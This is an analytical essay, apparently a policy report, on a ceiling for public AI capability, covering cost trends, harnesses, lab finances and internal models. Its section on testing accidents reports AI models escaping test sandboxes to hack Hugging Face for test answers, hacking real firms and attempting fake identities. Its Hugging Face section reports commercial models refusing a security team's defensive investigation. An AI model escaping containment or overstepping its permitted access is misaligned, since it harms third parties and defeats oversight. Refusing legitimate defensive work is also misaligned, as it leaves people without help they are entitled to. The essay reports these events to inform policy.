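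A government could still make the existing copies harder to use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, and most people reach models of that size through a company that runs them on its own servers. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Officials could forbid these companies to offer any model above the ceiling and have the Chinese apps removed from app stores. An attacker with money could still rent or buy the hardware to run the models. Smaller models need less hardware, and *a year to fix security* argues that almost anyone with "a bit of savings" can run GLM-5.3 Flash, a reduced version of GLM-5.3, day and night. Rules on hosting would therefore restrict ordinary users much more than the criminals they were meant to stop.

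## Cheaper and better-equipped models below the ceiling

If China and the United States agreed on a ceiling and every developer kept to it, the best model on sale would stop improving. But labs could keep releasing models below the limit, each cheaper to run than the last, and programmers could build better tools around existing models.

### Why the same ability gets cheaper

A lab pays for computing on every token a model writes, so an answer costs less if the model is smaller, writes less or runs on better chips. Small models have been catching up with much larger ones, partly through distillation. In August, Willison (2026) marveled at Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model that scored within a point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters.

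Newer models also need fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months.

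For Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. He found in *The plunging price of thought* that this cost had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Better chips explain little of the decline. Their performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so smaller models, better software and any cuts in the labs' profit margins must account for the remaining decline of almost ninefold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of AI is falling at four times the pace of the decline for DNA sequencing and 18 times that for lithium batteries.

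Individual price declines can be much steeper. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did roughly as well for $0.0004 a question. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) calls this a 725-fold decline. But Epoch AI warned in February that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle overall. Savings on real work are therefore probably smaller.

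Other estimates vary widely. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that list prices, adjusted for capability, speed and other features, fell 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold, between February 2024 and October 2026. It measures the price per token, so it misses the savings when a newer model needs fewer tokens. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, estimates that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year before.

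Fable 5.2, the strongest public model in November, cost $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index. The table shows what the same ability would cost later at each of the three rates if a government set the ceiling just above that model.

| Rate of decline | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold a year (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) | $26.54 | $7.70 | $2.23 |
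| 13-fold a year (Roodman) | $26.54 | $2.04 | $0.16 |
| 30-fold a year (CatalystNeuro) | $26.54 | $0.88 | $0.03 |

The top row is the safest guide for long, unfamiliar jobs, and the middle row is the safest guide for questions that resemble a test. The decline could also slow, because a model below some number of parameters is probably too small to be a good general agent, however a lab trains it.

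The falling price of ability also depends on new releases. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found that the prices of existing models stay the same, and that ability gets cheaper because buyers move to newer versions. A ceiling on capability would still allow cheaper new versions. A halt to all new models, including small ones like those OpenAI held back in June, would freeze prices as well as ability.

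### Muse Ember

Meta released Muse Ember, its smallest model, on 9 November, four weeks after the much larger Muse Wonder. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that Muse Ember costs $0.14 per test task. Muse Wonder scores 44 and costs $6.95 per task, about fifty times as much. The two models scored the same on a test of automating business workflows.

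The factor of fifty measures how much a customer saves by accepting a somewhat weaker model, not how far the price of a fixed ability has fallen, since Ember is eight points weaker. Claude Haiku 5.5 is a fairer comparison because it also scores 36, and it costs $0.41 per task, about three times as much as Ember. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which was on sale by early September, gives a better idea of how far the price has fallen. TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026) gives it a score of 37, at roughly ten times Ember's price per token. Meta therefore cut the token price of nearly the same ability by about 90% in ten weeks.

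TrustList also repeats Meta's statement that Ember was the first model trained using Muse Wonder Full, the stronger version of Muse Wonder. Labs under a ceiling could likewise improve the cheap models they sell by using a stronger one that they aren't allowed to sell. Ordinary users would then get some benefit from the labs' internal models, but only through lower prices.

Ember is clearly weak on factual knowledge. On one test, it answered 21.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 34.7% for Haiku 5.5 and 50.5% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Ember declined to answer 64% of the questions, so it made things up only half as often as Haiku.

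### Gains that leave the model unchanged

A web search tool would probably make up for much of what Ember doesn't know, without any change to its weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this kind of improvement a non-model gain. (This is Dan Altman of Google DeepMind, not OpenAI's Sam Altman.)

The simplest way to get better results without changing the model is to let it work for longer. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) compares four effort settings for Haiku 5.5. From the lowest setting to the highest, Haiku's score on the Intelligence Index rises from 24.6 to 36.2, and its cost per task rises from 9 cents to 41 cents. The difference in score is bigger than the one between Ember and Muse Wonder, even though the weights stay the same. Extra computing can also make up for a model's smaller size. Goemans and colleagues cite a method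 that let a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters perform on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

Harnesses can matter nearly as much. On Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, Artificial Analysis gives Ember 40.9% and Haiku 32.8%. Meta used the best published harness for each model and gives Haiku 39.2%, which removes most of Ember's lead. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

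A harness can also divide a job between several models. Schneier had already described a group that matched Fable 5 by combining cheaper models. In Meta's announcement, the founder of the coding tool Cline recommended Ember to teams that want to cut costs by running it as a "subagent", a helper that takes on parts of a larger job.

Memory can improve a product in much the same way. A harness may save notes from one job and show them to the model at the start of the next, so the product builds up information about its user while the weights stay fixed. Models that change their own weights as they learn are harder to build, because learning a new task often makes them worse at old ones. Goemans and colleagues expect such models to become more important, along with robots that use a language model to turn instructions into movement. Either could give people a much more useful product even if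 the ceiling never moved.

### How capability gets past a test of the bare model

Goemans and colleagues wrote about safety rules in general, but their argument creates a problem for any ceiling. Officials have to test a model to know whether it is under the limit, but a test before release can't cover every harness people build later, and once a good harness is public, anyone can copy it.

Suppose the limit is 30 on the Intelligence Index. Officials test Haiku 5.5 at its lowest effort setting, and it passes with 24.6. A customer then selects the highest setting, and the model scores 36.2. Competent officials would avoid that mistake by testing at full effort, but they couldn't test with a harness that nobody had written yet. If a model scores M in the official test, and better harnesses and longer running times add G(t) by time t, the public has a model that scores M + G(t), but the ceiling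 limits only M.

Officials could retest models already on sale whenever a better harness appeared. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers do this to keep track of risks. But enforcing a ceiling this way would mean withdrawing products that people had relied on for months, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. Officials could instead set the limit low enough to leave room for later gains, but that would also ban models that would have stayed under the ceiling.

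The paper also considers the objection that the underlying model still limits what a harness can achieve. Many of the best demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that as ability spreads, more people can do something dangerous, even if the best results still need the best model. That is a good answer about misuse, but it doesn't help someone who needs the best results. Epoch AI notes that further training has let models do tasks that earlier ones couldn't manage however long they ran. Complex harnesses may also add more to strong models than to weak ones, so the labs' internal models could gain more from the same tools. Public products would then rise above the ceiling, but the gap between them and the labs' internal systems could still grow.

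### What most people use AI for

Most people use AI for fairly simple things. *Half of Americans report using AI services* (Ipsos, 2026) found in an April poll that half of American adults had used an AI service in the past week, and that 59% of AI users had used one to write or edit text. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that about four in ten used chatbots to search for information. Of those with jobs, 38% used them for tasks at work. A quarter or less mentioned each of the other uses, such as making images or getting medical advice.

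Only 3% of US households pay for AI for personal use, according to CPTV, a public broadcaster. Even among people who used AI for work, only a third told Ipsos they had relied on a service their employer provided, while half had relied on a personal subscription or none at all. Epoch AI found that people with an employer's subscription were far more likely to use AI for work than people on free plans.

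So the public frontier probably isn't what limits most users. Someone who polishes emails with a free chatbot could pay for a better model today but hasn't. That is only indirect evidence that the free model is good enough, because some people can't afford a better one and others, like the customers put off by OpenAI's menu, don't know what they are missing. But companies can compete on price, habit and awareness below a ceiling. After the Fable order, David Pool of QA, a training company, similarly said that most businesses "don't need the functionality of the latest models".

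People on free plans would also be the last to notice a ceiling. Suppose a company can afford to give away a model that costs as little to run as Ember, $0.14 per task. At Roodman's rate, the cost of Fable 5.2's ability would fall from $26.54 per task to that level in about two years. If costs fell by 71% a year, it would take a little over four. Free models could keep improving throughout that time, even with the ceiling fully in force. For most people, the race on price and usefulness would therefore continue, and the models they use would also keep becoming more capable for a few years.

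### Professionals who already buy the best

Buyers who account for much of the spending behave differently. While the price of a fixed ability fell by 71% a year, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found that the average price people paid per token fell by only 17%. Buyers could have kept the whole saving by staying at the same level of ability, but they used most of it to get better models. The average is weighted by tokens, so a software company running agents all day counts far more than someone who asks a question once a week.

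The best reply to the case for cheap models is that these heavy users would lose the most. They already buy the strongest model on sale, so they would reach the ceiling on its first day. Lower prices wouldn't help them with jobs that model still can't do, and Hong's tests at Epoch AI suggest there are many.

In a July survey by Epoch AI, one in five workers said AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common was analyzing data, at 7.1% of respondents, followed by reading work documents, at 5.7%. Under a ceiling, those tasks could still get cheaper, but people would have to keep doing harder ones unless better harnesses let the models do them.

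The number of heavy users is also growing. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. A ceiling would probably come to hold back many people who hadn't noticed it at first.

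## What internal models do to people who cannot use them

Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still use software that an internal model helped repair, or keep data on a server that an internal model broke into. Under a ceiling on public models, the models above it would still affect ordinary people, but in fewer ways. There is good evidence that internal models affect outsiders through published research, repaired software and accidents during testing. There is much less evidence for the effects people worry about most, which are stolen models, lost jobs and concentrated power.

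### Proofs and encryption

In November Levent Alpöge, a Harvard mathematician who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mills reports that Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about where a function called the zeta function equals zero. If he was right, mathematicians can say very precisely how many prime numbers there are below any given number.

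Claude had made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis in the summer. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published on 10 August 2026, describes how an unreleased version raised the share of zeros proven to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic didn't expect the techniques behind that result to lead to a full proof. The full proof, which may have used different techniques, came about three months later.

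People can check the result without access to Claude because Alpöge published millions of lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. But Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, notes that the proof takes up more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had not yet shared a written paper. Outsiders can rely on the theorem right away, but they will probably need a strong model or a lot of time to learn anything from the argument. OpenAI has also published results from models it doesn't sell. According to Mills, one of them helped produce hundreds of proofs.

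These proofs have made little practical difference to most people so far. Mathematicians had already worked out many consequences of the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it was true, and a code-breaker could have made the same assumption.

Research on encryption could affect everyone much sooner. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography protects data with hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and governments are moving to it because large quantum computers could break older methods. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) explains that one paper describes a new attack, while the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

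The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Roughly, the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, n, but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. One such rate is n raised to the power log₂ n. For n = 1,024, that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, vastly fewer than 2¹⁰²⁴ but still far too many for any computer. An algorithm can therefore be a major discovery without being a practical way to read anyone's messages.

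The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for agreeing on secret keys and signing data. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organizations to keep moving to the new methods. NIST, the US agency responsible for the standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

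That same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of other, unpublished discoveries about current encryption. Britain's cybersecurity agency said these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

The public was fortunate that Anthropic chose to publish. A lab that discovered a practical attack on common encryption could keep it secret, and so could a government that the lab told. There's no evidence that any lab has done so, but outsiders can't tell from four published papers how many results a company has withheld.

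### Repairs to software that everyone uses

Anthropic designed Project Glasswing to help people who would never use Mythos Preview themselves. A member company uses the model to look for flaws in its own software, then releases fixes in an ordinary update. Anyone who installs the update benefits, even if they don't know the model exists. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, had gone unnoticed for 17 years and could have let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine.

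It is harder to say how much safer this made anyone. The count comes from the company that built the model, and many of the flaws might never have led to an attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

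Results from ExploitGym, a test built by academic researchers, also show a strong ability to exploit flaws. The test gives a model 898 tasks, in each of which it must turn a real vulnerability into a working attack. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54, while the other models tested solved fewer than 15 each (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Defenders can use this skill to work out which flaws are urgent, but they have to find the flaws first, and Epoch AI was unsure that Mythos Preview helped much with finding them.

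Repairs also protect only people who install them. A phone that no longer gets updates stays vulnerable, and Epoch AI's experiments with Firefox showed that attackers can learn from a published repair. Even so, these repairs are the clearest case of a restricted model helping people who couldn't use it.

Companies outside the program have to protect their own systems with public models, which often refuse this kind of work. Alex Stamos, the chief product officer of the software security company Corridor, told Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) that White House restrictions had made models harder to use for defense. Hugging Face had run into this problem in July, during an attack.

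### Accidents during testing

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the model-hosting company's infrastructure. Hugging Face didn't yet know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype it never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with ExploitGym, with some of their safeguards off. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

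The attack began on 9 July, the day Sol went on general sale, and ended on 13 July when Hugging Face cut off access. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later found that the models had reached an internal database, a small set of source code repositories and a store of 136 keys. They had also accessed five customer datasets with names or files that suggested a connection to the test. They had gained permission to change some systems, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the software it distributes or the public models on its site.

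Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and recommend that its users replace their access tokens. The models had also got into four accounts on four other services. OpenAI later deactivated the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

It isn't clear when OpenAI realized what had happened. The company says its security team discovered the activity internally. But *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't know its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's public disclosure, and that employees began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. If Reuters is right, Hugging Face had already stopped and investigated the attack before OpenAI knew its models were behind it.

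Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into the systems of real organizations during hacking exercises. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open.

| Model under test | Who was affected | What the model did when the target looked real |
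|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company that lost credentials and had several hundred rows of live data exposed | Recognized that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The owners of 15 systems that ran harmful software from the test, including a security company | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | A company with a vulnerable online application | Stopped |

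Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six of them, about one in 23,500, led to these break-ins. That rate is low, but labs run many tests and may not notice rare failures. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them only in late July. The two organizations it had managed to reach by then hadn't noticed anything.

Other testers soon found more cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* attributes two of them to Sol and the rest to Mythos 5. It also mentions attempts to create fake online identities and slip malicious code into an open-source project. Meta has reported similar escapes in its internal tests.

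Of the ways internal models affect outsiders, this one has the strongest evidence of harm, because Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction and both developers admitted what their models had done. But a public ceiling wouldn't have prevented any of it, because labs test models whether or not they plan to sell them. Two of the models involved, Opus 4.7 and Sol, were available for the public to buy. Missing safeguards and badly sealed test environments mattered more than whether a model was on sale. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in these tests.

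A ceiling could add to the danger if it meant labs used stronger models internally for longer. Patel says a lab that thinks a model is too dangerous for the public, but lets it build the next model, is like an owner who won't take a pit bull to the park but leaves it alone with a baby.

The attack on Hugging Face also showed how unequal access to models can hurt the victim. When its security team tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable, the models refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that the imbalance in access to models is hurting software security. OpenAI gave Hugging Face trusted access afterwards.

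Hugging Face itself said its experience wasn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and it advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. GLM-5.2 was less capable than the models the team was investigating, but it helped them do in hours what would usually have taken days. So defenders may not need the strongest model, as long as they have one that will do the work.

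### Stolen models and other leaks

The most serious leak would be the theft of an internal model's weights. A thief could run the model without the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI put around their public products. No such theft from either company is publicly known, but the fear of one is reasonable. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts security at the leading labs at roughly the third level of a scale from the research organization RAND. Security at that level can disrupt criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, but not attackers with greater resources. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights had urged labs to start investing in security immediately, in case AI advanced quickly.

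People have gained unauthorized access to an unreleased model, at least by accident. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, an article from the investment site Value the Markets, describes how GPT-5.5 and several other unreleased models briefly appeared in a menu in Codex. Some paying customers tried GPT-5.5 before it disappeared, but nobody got the weights, and OpenAI later sold the model to everyone.

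Anthropic made a bigger mistake in March, five days after documents about Mythos leaked. Digital Applied, a technology consultancy, reports that the company accidentally published the 512,000-line source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. Within hours people had copied it across the software site GitHub, and thousands of developers were studying it. Claude Code is a harness, so the leak could help programmers get more out of models that were already public.

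Training methods could help a rival build a new model, and RAND considers them harder to protect than weights because the knowledge is spread so widely. Its report lists 44 ways an attacker could get that knowledge, though these are risks rather than known thefts. The Claude Code leak revealed how Anthropic's product works, but not how the company trains Claude.

People who change jobs also take knowledge with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had done research at both companies. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports no leak of technical secrets by Coxon, but the posts in which he gave a warning as he left reached more than 100 million people overnight. The public can learn something from such warnings about models it can't see, but has little means of checking whether they are true.

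Even a successful theft might not end a ceiling for ordinary people. In the earlier example, the two labs' best models reach 100, 170 and 260 points over three generations while public models stay at 90. If a spy agency steals the 170-point model, the agency can use it, provided it has the computers to run it, but the public still has only the 90-point models. The agency also has good reason to hide the theft, because announcing it would alert the lab. And the stolen copy doesn't improve by itself, so the agency falls behind when the lab finishes its 260-point model.

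Some labs may have missed this point. The consultancy Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (2024) about a lab's security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's own had appeared in China. Gladstone's staff were baffled that the official expected a thief to reveal a stolen model.

The public would gain from a stolen model only if somebody shared its benefits. An activist might post the weights online, which would permanently make that level of capability public, or a company might distill the model into a product. Otherwise, ordinary users would be worse off, because a hostile group would have a stronger model than the people defending against it. A leak of methods is more likely to reach customers, since a rival that learns how to train a better model will usually want to sell it.

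### Effects on jobs

Lost jobs are much harder to trace to internal models than a break-in is. Patel wrote on 2 December that, as far as the data could show, AI had not yet automated white-collar jobs from end to end, and he linked to research from Yale's Budget Lab. He thought models that could start to do so were probably only a year or two away.

Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to companies not hiring rather than to layoffs, and suggests AI only as a possible cause.

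Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Goldman also estimates that employment in construction linked to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its trend. Those jobs don't simply cancel out the layoffs, because an unemployed graphic designer is unlikely to take a construction job. Companies may also prefer to blame AI for layoffs when they have really lost customers or hired too many people.

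None of these figures separates internal models from public ones. Most employers can use only what the labs sell, so public models probably caused most of AI's effect on jobs so far. If so, a strict ceiling would protect some workers, because their employers couldn't buy a model good enough to replace them.

That protection would be weaker if labs kept their frontier models internal and sold only narrower products, as some insiders have proposed. An accountant might lose clients to a service built on a model that neither she nor her firm could buy. If the model were public, she could at least use it to compete. This risk is plausible, but no figures support it yet.

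### The concentration of power

Patel's larger worry is that the leading company could become far too powerful if it alone can use the strongest models. One of his reasons is that a lead of a few months matters more when progress speeds up. Suppose that one lab is always three months ahead and that capability can be measured with a single score. If the score doubles every year, the lab's best model scores about 19% higher than anyone else's. If it doubles every three months, the lab's best model scores twice as high.

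A company in that position could find flaws in other people's software before its owners did, make discoveries sooner, or enter a new industry with better tools than the firms already in it. Governments could gain similar advantages if they got the strongest models before the public did. The unpublished discoveries about encryption are a small-scale example, because officials could act on the details while everyone else could only follow their advice.

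Some of this power already exists. Anthropic chose which companies could use Mythos Preview to repair their software, and in June the Commerce Department decided which organizations could get Mythos 5 back. Whoever makes these choices decides which companies get help first. There's far less evidence of a company or government using an internal model to gain lasting control over others. Anthropic and OpenAI still compete closely, and the strongest Chinese models are only months behind.

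But competition between two labs does little for people outside them. Patel thinks public deployment would help alert the public and governments, who would otherwise depend on announcements, leaks and occasional accidents. Millions of users can test a product in ways its developer never thought of, and some will publish what they find.

Releasing models publicly wouldn't spread power evenly, either. A company that can pay for a thousand copies of Fable 5.2 gets more from it than someone with a basic subscription. But the subscriber still has a tool that works for her, and a ceiling would take away her chance of a better one.

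### Benefits without access

Supporters of a ceiling can reply that people mostly need a strong model's results, not the model itself. A driver doesn't have to run Mythos 5 to be safer with a repaired phone, and a mathematician can use Alpöge's theorem without an Anthropic account. If a model can hack well enough to threaten hospitals, it may be better to give a few defenders the model and everyone else the updates.

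This reply works well for problems that many people share. A lab or software company has good reason to fix a flaw in a popular browser, because one fix helps everyone who uses it. The reply is much weaker for problems that matter to only one person or business. No lab is likely to assign its best internal model to a small charity's database or a tenant's dispute with her landlord. Even Hugging Face, a well-known company, had to find another model in July when the commercial ones refused to help.

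Many of the benefits don't depend on a permanent ceiling. Glasswing gave defenders a two-month head start before Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic could have published its mathematics and also sold the model that produced it. The case for holding back a model therefore has to rest on the harm its release would do. For hacking, that harm is easy to describe, and limiting one ability may prevent much of it. For general work such as writing, analysis and teaching, people would lose the chance to use a better model on their own problems, and nothing in the reply makes up for that.

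## Whether a public ceiling slows or speeds work inside the labs

People disagree about whether a ceiling would slow the labs' own work by cutting the sales that pay for training, or speed it up by sparing the labs the work and scrutiny of a public release.

### Sales that pay for training

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. It spent $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company mainly blamed the computing power it had to buy on short-term contracts. Excluding stock-based pay and charitable contributions, it made a profit of 15% of revenue.

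OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, so it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned. Its revenue isn't quite comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

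A ceiling would let Anthropic and OpenAI keep selling their current models, but they could no longer win customers by releasing better ones, which is one of the main ways they compete. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's slower quarterly growth partly to models that had fallen behind competitors' in practical use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. If no lab could release a better model, price would matter more. Price cuts and discounts already cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters.

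Even a large loss of sales wouldn't stop Anthropic's next training run. On 30 September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If a ceiling cut its revenue in half while its costs stayed the same, it would lose about $9 billion a quarter, and these reserves would last four years. But the company has also committed to spending about $895 billion, six times its reserves, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It can't pay for that without rising sales or new investors, so a ceiling would hurt it more in later years than in the first.

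OpenAI would be in trouble sooner. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and the $11 billion it has raised so far in this round would cover about one quarter's loss. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a startup founder who thought outsiders exaggerate the chance that labs will keep models secret. The founder said in 2025 that labs have to raise another $20 billion every year, and that to do so they have to show investors growing revenue.

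Some investors, though, may be paying for the prospect of recursive self-improvement instead. On Mowshowitz's reading, "closing the loop" in this way is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. These investors might put up with several years of weak sales. They would be less patient if they thought the ceiling was permanent, since the company would then need some way to make money from a model it could never sell directly.

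### What labs would save by not releasing

Patel expects the leading labs to stop releasing anything close to their best internal models, even if no government tells them to, because release has growing drawbacks and shrinking benefits. Before a release, a lab has to build classifiers and interfaces, set up secure versions with its cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model to make slides and animated videos, which does nothing for AI research. All of this slows the cycle in which models help to build better models. If each release also threatens another group of workers, the lab risks a backlash that it could avoid by doing its research privately. Patel thinks the revenue from today's models is small compared with what a lab could earn by reaching superintelligence first.

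Under a ceiling, the government would decide for the labs that models above the limit stay unreleased. The labs could skip the work of releasing those models and reuse the computing power that had served any customers who left.

There may not be much of that computing power to gain. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes figures that Patel took from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimates that Anthropic accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year, and that more than 70% of the company's computing goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. That leaves less than 30% for customers. If half of that became available, research computing could grow by about a fifth, from 70% of the total to 85%. If every customer left, it could grow by 43%, but only once.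 Anthropic's total operating expenses rose by 65% between the second and third quarters, which it could hardly have afforded without customers or investors.

The time that staff would save is harder to estimate. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), a newsletter article, quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, as writing in September that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He added that it had raised productivity so much that some products planned for the middle of 2027 would come out at the company's developer event that autumn. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

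Sottiaux was praising a product that had gone on sale two days earlier, and he was describing the benefits of using Astra. OpenAI had those benefits whether or not it released the model. The only added benefit of secrecy was that competitors couldn't use Astra. Under a ceiling on all American labs, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have a strong hidden model, so neither would necessarily gain on the other. Both would gain on smaller developers, who now buy the large labs' models to help with their own work.

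For a year or two, a ceiling would probably speed up the richest labs a little, because they could afford to continue and would have fewer distractions. After that, lost sales would matter more, unless investors were still willing to fund research with no expected product. A lab with small reserves might slow down immediately.

### How large the gap has been

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Both figures come from Buck's *How useful is the information you get*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research. They aren't quite comparable, because a pretrained model still needs months of further training and testing, while the o1 period starts in November 2023, when an early version already existed, and ends with the release in September 2024.

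By 2026 the gap seemed shorter. Buck guessed that a job at a leading lab gave a safety researcher about as much useful information as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and lab employees he asked gave similar answers. That information includes things like how a company trains its models to behave, so his estimate doesn't directly measure the gap in capability. But his explanation applies to capability too. Labs now release models fairly soon after training and testing them, because a competitor would otherwise release something better first.

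The gap was somewhat longer for the Mythos models, which Anthropic held back. Its staff first used Mythos Preview about three and a half months before Fable 5 launched.

Buck expected competition to shrink the gap further for a while. But he thought the gap could widen again if one company got so far ahead that it no longer had to hurry, which might happen if its models sped up its research. A ceiling could remove the same pressure from every lab, because none would have to worry that a competitor might release a stronger model next week.

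In August Anthropic disclosed a model it had no plans to release at all. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* describes the company's risk report, which calls the model only "Model 2". Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Staff used both models heavily for coding, agents and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

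Model 2 is good evidence that the gap exists but poor evidence of its size. Anthropic had trouble measuring the model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The public can also catch up to a model that a company never releases. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and either may be better than Model 2 was in August. The date users can get an equally capable model matters more to them than whether it has the same name.

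### Why the same delay means a larger gap

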